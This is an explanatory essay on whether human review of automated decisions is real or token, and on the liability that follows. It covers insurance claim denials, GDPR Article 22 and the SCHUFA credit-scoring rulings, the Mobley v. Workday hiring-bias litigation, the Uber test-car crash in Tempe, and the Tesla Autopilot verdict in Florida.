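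California has since tightened the statute. Under its Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, an AI tool may not itself deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. The reviewing physician must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history, and a tool may not base its decision solely on group data. A doctor who sees only two codes and a coverage policy would have trouble meeting that standard. Insurers may still approve claims automatically, so the law requires a doctor only where a mistake would deprive the patient of care or money.

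### SCHUFA and Article 22

European law restricts decisions made without a human, rather than requiring a professional to decide. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by legislation or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

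The word "solely" seems to leave companies an easy way around the rule, because they can have an employee approve each result. Case C-634/21 involved a similar arrangement, with the work split between two companies. A bank refused a loan to an applicant, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA sent it a negative assessment. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had used them. SCHUFA gave OQ the score and a general description of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse took no action against SCHUFA, so OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court.

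In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score almost always led a bank to refuse a loan. It also saw a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to applicants, and the bank could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

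The ruling puts legal duties on the company that produced the score, even though nobody there decided whether to lend. SCHUFA must qualify for one of the exceptions and explain its scoring. If it breaches the GDPR and causes damage, it must pay compensation unless it proves that it was not in any way responsible.

SCHUFA's duties now depend on how its customers use its scores, which it has little way of checking. After the judgment, it said most customers considered the score important but not usually decisive. A high refusal rate is also ambiguous evidence, because loan officers may never have thought about the applications, or may have considered them and agreed that people with very low scores were bad risks.

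In February 2025 the Court ruled on case C-203/22, in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found CK not creditworthy enough. The Court held that the credit agency must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to CK's data. A complex formula is not enough, but it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the agency's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation. Such an explanation helps people challenge a score, and it could also help a loan officer judge whether the score made sense for a particular applicant.

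Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and replaced its Article 22 in February 2026. The new version allows most fully automated decisions as long as people can learn about them, comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. A decision counts as fully automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it, so a token signature doesn't exempt it from these rules.

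In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which fully automated decisions are allowed. A company could call automation "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. This would make automated lending easier to justify, and a human would review many borrowers' applications only if they were refused and asked for a review. The proposal needed the approval of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states.

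### How to tell whether a review is real

European data protection authorities published guidance on Article 22 in 2017 and revised it in early 2018. They wrote that human oversight must be more than a "token gesture", and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Together with the court cases, the guidance suggests checking how long the reviewer had, what they could see, whether they were free to disagree, and how often they did.

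Review time is the easiest evidence of human oversight to measure, and a time of 1.2 seconds can be enough to show that approval was in name only. It is weaker evidence in ordinary cases, because a reviewer may need only a few seconds to notice that a bill lacks a diagnosis code, and an insurer that wanted to look careful could make its doctors keep each claim open for a minute.

The reviewer also needs information besides the system's output. A loan officer can't tell from a score alone whether it is wrong, but sometimes can with a recent payslip. But good information doesn't guarantee a good decision. In van Terheyden's first appeal, the Cigna doctor cited the patient's records and still upheld the denial.

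A reviewer with the formal power to approve a decision may still lack real authority over it. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the insurance industry, describes internal documents from the UnitedHealth subsidiary that makes nH Predict. The documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the tool predicted, and staff who missed it risked discipline. If the target applied to the average stay, an employee who allowed one patient five extra days would have had to shorten other patients' stays to compensate. Cigna put milder pressure on its medical directors, who received a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx claims they had handled.

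In a Dutch case about drivers dismissed for suspected fraud, Uber said that employees had reviewed the decisions. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge those employees had. It makes sense to require the company to produce this evidence, since it holds the information about its own reviewers.

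The rate at which reviewers overrule the system is informative only alongside the system's error rate. Suppose an audit finds that 50 of every 1,000 denials are wrong and that reviewers reverse 10 of every 1,000. Even if all 10 reversals are correct, the reviewers miss 40 errors and catch only 20%. In general, the share of errors caught can't be higher than the share of decisions overruled divided by the share that are wrong. If only 10 of every 1,000 denials were wrong, the same 10 reversals could mean that the reviewers caught every error, or that they reversed 10 correct denials and missed every error.

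Appeals are a poor substitute for an audit. The complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that is 200 appeals and 180 reversals. If every reversal was correct, at least 180 of the denials were wrong, but the figures are not enough to tell whether the 99,800 that nobody appealed were wrong too. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the figures don't support the popular claim that the tool has a "90% error rate". A company could estimate the error rate better by having doctors decide a random sample of claims from the full file, without seeing the system's answer, and comparing the results.

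### Whether oversight rules excuse bad systems

Ben Green, a scholar at the University of Michigan, thinks requiring human review is often a mistake. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies on how public bodies should use algorithms. Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, as Article 22 does. Others stressed that officials could depart from the algorithm, or required "meaningful" human input. Green's first objection is that people mostly can't do what these policies ask. They are prone to automation bias, and when they do overrule an algorithm, they often do it in the wrong cases. In experiments Green ran with the computer scientist Yiling Chen, people using a risk score were bad at judging both its accuracy and their own.

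Green's second objection is that human oversight rules do harm because they look like a safeguard. An agency can buy a tool too unreliable to use alone and justify it by saying that an official will make the final decision. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official. Green would instead make agencies justify using the algorithm at all, and show evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public and its representatives approve it. The EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, relies heavily on the kind of reviewer he doubts.

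Even a flawed check can leave someone answerable. If Cigna's plans had said that software would decide, the patients would have had no broken promise to sue over, and their ERISA claim would have been far weaker. The rule that a doctor must decide gave the patients a claim against the company that told the doctors how to work, even if, as alleged, it did not make the doctors careful.

But the reply depends on courts examining the review behind the signature. If Drozd had accepted that pressing the button was enough, the doctors' signatures would have protected Cigna, which is what Green fears. The same rule can make a company liable or protect it, depending on whether a judge asks about the reviewers' time, information, authority and results. The California case is against Cigna, not the doctors who signed. Suing one of them for carelessness would probably not reach the people who chose the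 list, the workload and the scorecards.

Green's proposal and the reply are compatible. An insurer could be required to prove, before using a system, that its doctors catch the system's errors, and still keep a named doctor responsible for each denial. Under that requirement, Cigna in 2014 would have had to give doctors the full files for a sample of the nerve tests it planned to stop covering and count how many they would have paid for. This would have cost little compared with the $2.4 million a year Cigna expected to save.

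## Hiring software and Mobley v. Workday

Like SCHUFA's credit scores, hiring software is usually made by one company and used by another to make decisions. Workday, a Californian company, sells programs that more than 11,500 organizations use for human resources, payroll and purchasing. Many employers take job applications through a Workday page on their own website, and some turn on features that grade the applicants. Rejected applicants rarely know whether a recruiter, a program or both had a part in the decision.

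Three features are in dispute. Candidate Skills Match compares the skills in a job posting with those in a résumé and rates the match for the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Spotlight measures how well an application fits a job. Fetch searches an employer's past applicants for people to suggest for new openings. Workday acquired Spotlight and Fetch when it bought HiredScore in 2024. Each employer decides whether to use these features, and Workday says most of its customers never used Candidate Skills Match, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026).

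Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday and was rejected every time. One of those rejections, he says, came from Hewlett Packard, for a job whose requirements matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor. He applied to another company, Unum, at 12:55 one morning and was rejected by 1:50. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. He alleged that Workday's tools learned from employers' existing staff and so favored similar applicants, and that personality tests required by some employers screened out people with mental health conditions.

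### Why a software company can count as an employer's agent

Mobley sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race and sex, and under federal laws on age and disability. These laws apply to employers, and Workday argued that it was only a software vendor. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it. In July she allowed the main part of the amended complaint to proceed, in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024).

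Lin started from the definition of "employer", which in all three statutes includes "any agent" of an employer. In this legal sense, an agent is someone who acts on another's behalf, whether or not AI is involved. Appeals courts in other parts of the country had held outside companies liable as agents when an employer delegated to them something employers traditionally do, such as hiring or firing. Lin followed them. She found it plausible that Workday's customers had delegated to it the job of rejecting candidates, because its website advertised "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward" and Mobley's rejections had arrived in the middle of the night.

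Workday relied on a 1993 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California, that individual supervisors are not liable under Title VII. Lin thought the reasons for that decision did not apply. Supervisors have limited money and their employers already control them closely, whereas Workday is a large company whose customers do not closely control its tools. She asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that knew its tool screened out graduates of historically Black colleges and sold it without telling customers. The lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination, so nobody would be liable if the vendor could not be liable as an agent.

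Lin also refused to treat software differently from a person reading résumés. The statutes don't draw that distinction, and earlier courts had looked at which function the employer delegated, not how the agent performed it. In one case, a benefits administrator used mortality tables that gave women lower retirement benefits than men. Under Workday's argument, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculation.

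The theory does not cover every vendor. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birthdate and discards everyone over forty, the company that made the spreadsheet is not an agent, because its product plays no part in choosing whom to hire. A vendor's risk of liability therefore grows as its software does more of the choosing.

Lin's theory is open to the objection that an agent normally acts under the control of the party it serves, while employers cannot see how a vendor's model ranks people. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, replies that a right to control is enough, even if unused, and that employers keep one because they can switch a feature off, override a result or end the contract. This control is limited, since an employer can reject a score without being able to tell why it was low. No appeals court has yet ruled on the theory in Mobley's case.

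### Liability without intent

American law recognizes two main kinds of discrimination claim. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, so the claimant must prove a motive. Disparate impact, which requires no proof of motive, means using a practice that looks neutral but disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification.

Lin dismissed Mobley's disparate treatment claims. Mobley argued that Workday knew its tools had discriminatory effects, but under Ninth Circuit precedent, awareness is not enough to prove intent. A vendor could therefore be nearly certain that its tool would reject older people at a higher rate and still not "intend" to discriminate, even though such certainty would usually count as intent. Lin let the disparate impact claims continue.

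Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job, and a tool trained on past hires has learned to mark down applicants with career gaps. The tool receives no data on applicants' sex, but more women than men have gaps, often because they have cared for children.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants without a gap | 450 | 300 |
| Shortlisted (50%) | 225 | 150 |
| Applicants with a gap | 50 | 200 |
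| Shortlisted (10%) | 5 | 20 |
| Total shortlisted | 230 (46%) | 170 (34%) |

The tool treats a man and a woman with the same record identically, so there is no disparate treatment. But under guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a selection rate for one group below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is evidence of adverse impact. Here the ratio is 34 to 46, or 0.74, which is below that threshold.

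A defendant whose tool fails this comparison can still defend it under Title VII by showing that the practice is job-related and necessary to the business, for instance with evidence that people with gaps perform worse. The claimant can respond by proposing a less harmful alternative. For example, if the tool still shortlisted 400 people but took 30% of those with a gap and about 43% of those without, it would pick 210 men and 190 women, a ratio of 0.90. The defense is easier in age cases, because the employer only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. The four-fifths guideline does not cover age, so age claimants rely on other statistics.

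Disparate impact therefore resembles strict liability, except that the defendant has a defense. It suits automated decisions well because a tool has no motive to uncover, and anyone with the data can count its effects.

### The age collective and what followed

In May 2025 Lin granted preliminary certification of a collective action for age discrimination, so people in a similar position can be told about the suit and choose to join it. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 or over who applied for jobs through Workday since September 24, 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Applicants meet that description if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received that result or Workday rejected them automatically.

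Workday argued that it does not recommend applicants, that employers can ignore its scores, and that every job and applicant is different. Lin replied that a "low" score could amount to denying a recommendation, and that all members of the group had allegedly been "required to compete" on unequal terms, regardless of how much weight each employer gave the scores. An applicant can therefore seek an order stopping the practice without proving that they would have got the job, though a claim for money may require such individual proof. The standard at this stage was low. Workday said that applicants had received 1.1 billion rejections through its software in the period, and Lin held that the size of the group was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case.

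In July 2025 Lin extended the collective to HiredScore's features, and in December she approved a plan for notifying applicants, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. People had until March 7, 2026 to join. HR Dive (2026) reported that on March 6 Lin rejected Workday's argument that the age statute protects employees but not applicants from disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts have accepted that argument, so it could still defeat the age claims on appeal. In July 2026 Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately because she found that an early appeal would not bring the case closer to its end, according to Mealey's' *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

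The plaintiffs have had trouble getting evidence. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its own bias tests, because its lawyers had chosen the data and used the results to give legal advice (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). Workday can tell the public that it tests its products for bias while keeping the results from the people suing it. The judge also found that Workday did not control its customers' applicant data, although some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday.

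In June, Lin let claims under California's employment law proceed and held that Workday would be responsible for its own conduct under that law, whether or not its customers were liable.

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. They say Black applicants' rejection rates differ from what chance would produce by more than 18 standard deviations, and women's by more than 15, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. These figures make chance a very unlikely explanation, but they don't measure how large the gaps are. In the career-gap example, a 12-point difference among 1,000 applicants is only about 3.9 standard deviations. If a tool shortlisted 50% of a million men and 49% of a million women, the difference would be about 14 standard deviations, but the ratio of the rates would be 0.98, which passes the four-fifths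 comparison.

On November 10 Workday opposed the classes and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes the filing, in which Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age or give an opinion on causation, and that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

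The last point proves little without rejection rates broken down by age, because most applications fail everywhere and both groups will include rejections. If the rates were the same in both groups, the tools would seem to make no difference. The missing causation evidence is a bigger problem for the plaintiffs, who must eventually link the disparity to the software. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members could still sue separately, but few people would pay for a federal lawsuit over one rejected application.

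### Texas requires intent and Colorado chose reasonable care

Federal agencies have largely stopped pursuing disparate impact claims. An executive order in April 2025 made them a low priority, and that September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which had supported Mobley in 2024, ordered its staff to close all such investigations. Individuals can still sue, and states have written their own rules.

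The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on January 1, 2026. It forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to unlawfully discriminate against a protected class. Under the act, disparate impact alone is not enough to prove that intent. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem.

Colorado's 2024 law, as passed, requires developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, including hiring tools, to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, which covers effects as well as treatment. Employers would have to assess a tool's impact, tell applicants about the tool, explain rejections and offer an appeal, with human review where feasible. Again, only the attorney general could sue. Lawmakers postponed the start from February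 to June 30, 2026, which was still the date when HR Dive described the law in March. They may have changed the law since, because The Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (November 2026) lists Illinois, Connecticut, California, New Jersey and New York as having such protections, but not Colorado.

The career-gap tool would probably be lawful under the Texas act, since nobody built it to exclude women. Under Colorado's 2024 text, the outcome would depend on whether the vendor and the employer had tested it and acted on the results. Under Title VII, which applies in both states, they would have to justify the 0.74 ratio even if they had been careful.

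Supporters of an intent rule can argue that companies should not be penalized for disparities they did not intend, particularly when these reflect differences in who applies or in applicants' experience. Under such a rule, a company also knows in advance what it must avoid. But the rule gives companies little reason to look for disparities, and with software there may be no biased person to find. A duty of care gives companies a reason to test, but as with any negligence standard, a company can complete every assessment and still leave applicants with a biased tool and no remedy. Disparate impact covers those applicants but leads to long and expensive arguments over statistics.

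### When the employer reviews the candidates

Workday says its tools do not make hiring decisions and that its customers keep full control. If recruiters do decide, the case against Workday as an agent weakens, and responsibility rests more heavily on the employers. Chang would make this depend on what recruiters do in practice. The vendor would be an agent if recruiters could reject its recommendations but almost never do, but not if they treat its score as one input among several. The evidence that distinguishes real review from token approval in insurance and credit would also be useful here.

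Genuine human review does not remove the employer's liability under federal law, which applies whether a person or a program produced the disparity. Review can reduce the disparity, but only if recruiters check the rejected applications. In the career-gap example, recruiters who interview from the shortlist never see the 330 women the tool left out. If they read all 600 rejected files and restored 40 women and 10 men, the selection rates would become 42% for women and 48% for men, a ratio of 0.875. Hiring equal numbers of men and women from the original shortlist would not cure the problem, because the Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that a balanced final result does not excuse a discriminatory stage in the hiring process.

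Vendors object that liability as agents would cripple the software business. Chang answers that staffing agencies have faced such liability for decades, and that vendors and employers already use contracts to decide which of them pays a legal cost. Such a contract can require Workday to reimburse an employer, or the reverse, but it does not bind the applicant, who can still sue either one.

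## Drivers who supervise automation

A driver who supervises a self-driving car is a human on the loop. Unlike a recruiter, who can take days over a shortlist, the driver may have two seconds to correct the car after hours in which it needed no correction.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels of driving automation in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). They differ in how much the car does and in who must watch the road:

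| Level | What the car does | Who must watch the road |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings and momentary help, such as emergency braking | The driver |
| 1 | Steers or controls its speed | The driver |
| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | The driver, constantly |
| 3 | Drives itself in limited conditions | The car, but the person must take over when it asks |
| 4 | Drives itself in limited conditions | The car |
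| 5 | Drives itself in all conditions | The car |

Up to SAE Level 2, the person is driving, even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel. The levels describe what a design expects of people, whether or not they do it. In SAE's example, someone who stops watching the road while using cruise control "still has the role of driver". From Level 3 up, the person no longer has to look out for hazards, and Britain has passed a law to protect people in self-driving cars from prosecution for how the car drives.

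These are engineering definitions and don't settle who is liable. They also don't fit test vehicles well. In 2018 Uber was developing a car meant to reach Level 4, but the software was unfinished, so a person had to watch it as closely as a Level 2 driver would.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg pushed her bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. An Uber test car, a modified Volvo, was approaching at 44 mph with Rafaela Vasquez in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the next few seconds from the car's data and cameras in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

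| Seconds before impact | The software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down toward her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object that will stay still | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
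| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, and delays braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

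The sensors detected Herzberg in time. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept treating her as a new object with no history of movement, although she was walking steadily across the road. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had reason to foresee such crossings, because it trained its drivers to expect jaywalkers and its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

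Uber deliberately built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently without need. In an emergency, the software waited while it checked the hazard or the driver took over. It did not alert the driver when the delay began. If the car could no longer avoid the crash when the delay ended, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to soften an impact. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up. The software had already lost more than four seconds when the emergency began, and braking from that point within the limit would have cut the impact speed only to about 35 mph.

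Volvo had fitted the car with emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and left Volvo's braking on. So the precaution was available, and Uber would have had trouble arguing under the Hand formula from *Carroll Towing* that the engineering cost more than the risk to pedestrians.

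Vasquez could have prevented the crash too. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking. Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including once for 26.5 seconds on the same part of Mill Avenue during an earlier lap. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction.

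The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and failure to guard against inattention as contributing causes. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. These are not findings of legal fault. Federal law bars the use of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a suit for damages over the accident, so a civil jury would have had to establish the same facts from other evidence.

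### How Uber supervised its test drivers

Uber at first put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. In autumn 2017 it gave both jobs to the driver, which let it run more cars. The NTSB thought this removed a safeguard. If two people each independently looked away 34% of the time, both would be looking away about 12% of the time. The second person's laptop work would have raised that figure, but having a colleague in the next seat also discourages a driver from watching television.

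Each car had a camera facing the driver, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Uber still caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. The stated penalty was dismissal, but nine were retrained instead. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked recordings of Vasquez, who had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and received a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017.

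The NTSB attributed the Uber driver's inattention to automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully when it seldom fails. Complacency is closely related to automation bias and gets worse as the system improves. Researchers have found it in air traffic control and industrial monitoring, and the NTSB concluded that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation. This doesn't excuse the driver for streaming a show, but it means Uber could foresee inattentive drivers as easily as jaywalkers. After the crash, Uber went back to two people per car and installed cameras that alert the driver and a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds.

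Arizona also scrutinized companies less when a driver was in the car. It required companies testing cars with nobody inside to state in writing that the cars met certain basic conditions. Uber submitted nothing, because companies with a person on board did not have to. Ben Green's objection that human oversight rules make people comfortable with unreliable systems applies well to Arizona's approach.

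### Why prosecutors charged only the driver

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, so they passed the case to Yavapai County, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). In a letter of March 4, 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" but did not explain why. Because this finding removed the conflict of interest, she returned the case to Maricopa so that its prosecutors could consider other charges.

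Arizona's criminal code suggests why Uber was hard to prosecute. A company generally commits a felony there only if it fails to perform a specific legal duty, or if its directors or a senior manager commit, authorize or recklessly tolerate the criminal conduct. Uber had broken no specific duty, since Arizona imposed almost none on test cars with drivers, and switching off Volvo's automatic braking breached no federal safety standard. To rely on a senior manager's conduct, prosecutors would have had to find one who knew how serious the danger was or was grossly careless about it. The decisions to use one driver, disable the Volvo system and leave the recordings unwatched were separate, and each had a business or technical explanation. Uber's supervisors did not know what Vasquez was doing because they seldom watched the recordings, much as the company in the Law Commission's example does not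 know what is in the unread messages it sends to investors.

The case against Vasquez was much simpler. She was one person with one task, and an Arizona statute forbids drivers to watch video while driving. The recordings that might have got her fired months earlier became evidence against her. She told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", and the dashcam footage seemed to support her because Herzberg appears only about two seconds before the impact. But Polk doubted that the video showed what a driver would have seen and recommended expert analysis. Police had already driven the same car at the same time of night toward an officer in dark clothes, whom the driver saw from 637 feet away.

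Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, a felony with a minimum sentence of one year in prison, according to the Phoenix television station ABC15. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). Under the plea deal, the conviction could become a misdemeanor if she completed probation.

Negligent homicide covers a person who causes a death by grossly failing to notice a serious risk. Endangerment requires recklessness but not a death. Vasquez therefore admitted to a more culpable state of mind in return for a lighter charge.

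Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, Fortune (2019) reported. If the family had sued, Uber would have been vicariously liable for the negligence of its employee, Vasquez. It could have argued that Herzberg was partly at fault, but blaming Vasquez would not have reduced what it owed.

### How a Florida jury reached $243 million

Tesla can blame its drivers in a way Uber could not, because they are its customers, not its employees. Its Autopilot feature steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver must still watch the road, as at Level 2. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes blaming the driver as Tesla's usual strategy. That strategy had worked at the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, where the driver had been drinking and was himself the plaintiff. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the victims were bystanders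 for the first time.

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot through Key Largo, Florida. He had set the cruise control to 45 mph but was pressing the accelerator, which overrode it and took the car to 62 mph, according to CleanTechnica (2025). He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died and he was injured.

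Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued McGee separately and settled with him (Fortune, 2025). Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement, according to the news site Electrek (2026), and went to trial in a federal court in Miami. In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%.

Under comparative fault, the jury first puts a value on the harm and then divides that amount according to fault. The law firm Hanson Bridgett reports that the jury valued the losses of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Tesla's share of Angulo's compensation was $23.1 million, which implies a full award of $70 million.

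| | Full compensation | Tesla's 33% | McGee's 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's family | $59.0 million | $19.5 million | $39.5 million |
| Angulo | $70.0 million | $23.1 million | $46.9 million |
| Total compensation | $129.0 million | $42.6 million | $86.4 million |
| Punitive damages | | $200.0 million | |
| Tesla's total | | $242.6 million | |

Each percentage point of fault was worth $1.29 million in damages. Florida makes each party pay only for its own share of fault, so Tesla does not owe McGee's $86.4 million. For that part, the victims receive only what he paid to settle. In some other states, where a victim can collect everything from any liable defendant, Tesla could have owed the whole $129 million and had to pursue McGee for his share.

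Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders, which mattered a great deal because they had no fault of their own that could reduce their damages. If McGee had suffered a $10 million injury himself and sued Tesla, his own fault would have reduced the award to $3.3 million under the rule that applied in 2019. Florida has since barred claims by people who are more than half responsible for their own injuries, so after a crash today he would get nothing.

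The percentages do not apply to the $200 million in punitive damages, because punitive damages punish a defendant for its own conduct. Florida allows them only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence, which in this context means a conscious disregard for other people's safety. Tesla's state of mind therefore mattered for punitive damages, whereas compensation required proof only that the car was defective and that the defect contributed to the crash.

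### Monitoring, marketing and warnings as evidence

Nobody proved that McGee's car had departed from its design. Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation in an *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). She left the jury to decide whether the design was defective and the warnings inadequate, which shifted attention from what the car did to what Tesla expected of its drivers.

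A manufacturer that relies on drivers to watch the road has to consider what happens when they don't. In 2017, two years before the Key Largo crash, the NTSB responded to a 2016 crash in Williston, Florida, by recommending that six makers of Level 2 systems find better ways to detect when drivers aren't paying attention and alert them. In 2019 Autopilot checked for attention mainly by detecting hands on the steering wheel, which doesn't show where a driver is looking. A driver's inattention can therefore count against both the driver and the company.

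Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) identifies two main theories of design defect: that Tesla did too little to keep drivers attentive, and that it let them use Autopilot on roads for which it had not designed the feature. Causation is easier to show for the road restriction. Better monitoring would have had to get McGee's eyes back on the road within the few seconds he spent looking for his phone. If Autopilot had been unavailable on that road, he would have had to steer, and he would have been less likely to reach for the phone. Such a restriction was technically possible, since Uber's test cars would drive themselves only on routes that Uber had mapped. The comparison is limited, though, because Uber had five such routes around Tempe, while Tesla sells cars to drive anywhere.

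The plaintiffs also argued that the name "Autopilot" exaggerated what the feature could do, and they relied on public claims by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk. Marketing can help explain a driver's behavior. If McGee thought the car would stop for obstacles, his mistake of looking for a phone was less surprising, and Tesla had encouraged it. The law firm WSHB, writing from the defense side, describes the marketing as the plaintiffs' basis for punitive damages, since it suggested that Tesla promised more than it knew the system could safely do.

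This evidence had weaknesses. Bloom criticized the plaintiffs for taking some statements out of context, according to Hanson Bridgett. She had also dismissed the misrepresentation claim, so Tesla can argue that the jury punished it for statements it could no longer be held liable for. McGee admitted he was distracted.

Tesla's owner's manual told drivers to pay attention, and Bloom thought its warnings appeared unambiguous. But the plaintiffs argued that the warnings were "inadequate due to their inaccessibility", according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Autopilot Suit Over Fatal Florida Crash Goes to Trial* (2025). A warning protects a manufacturer only if it is likely to reach the person it is meant for, and few people read a car's manual, but every buyer sees the product's name.

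### Tesla's appeal

In February 2026 Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

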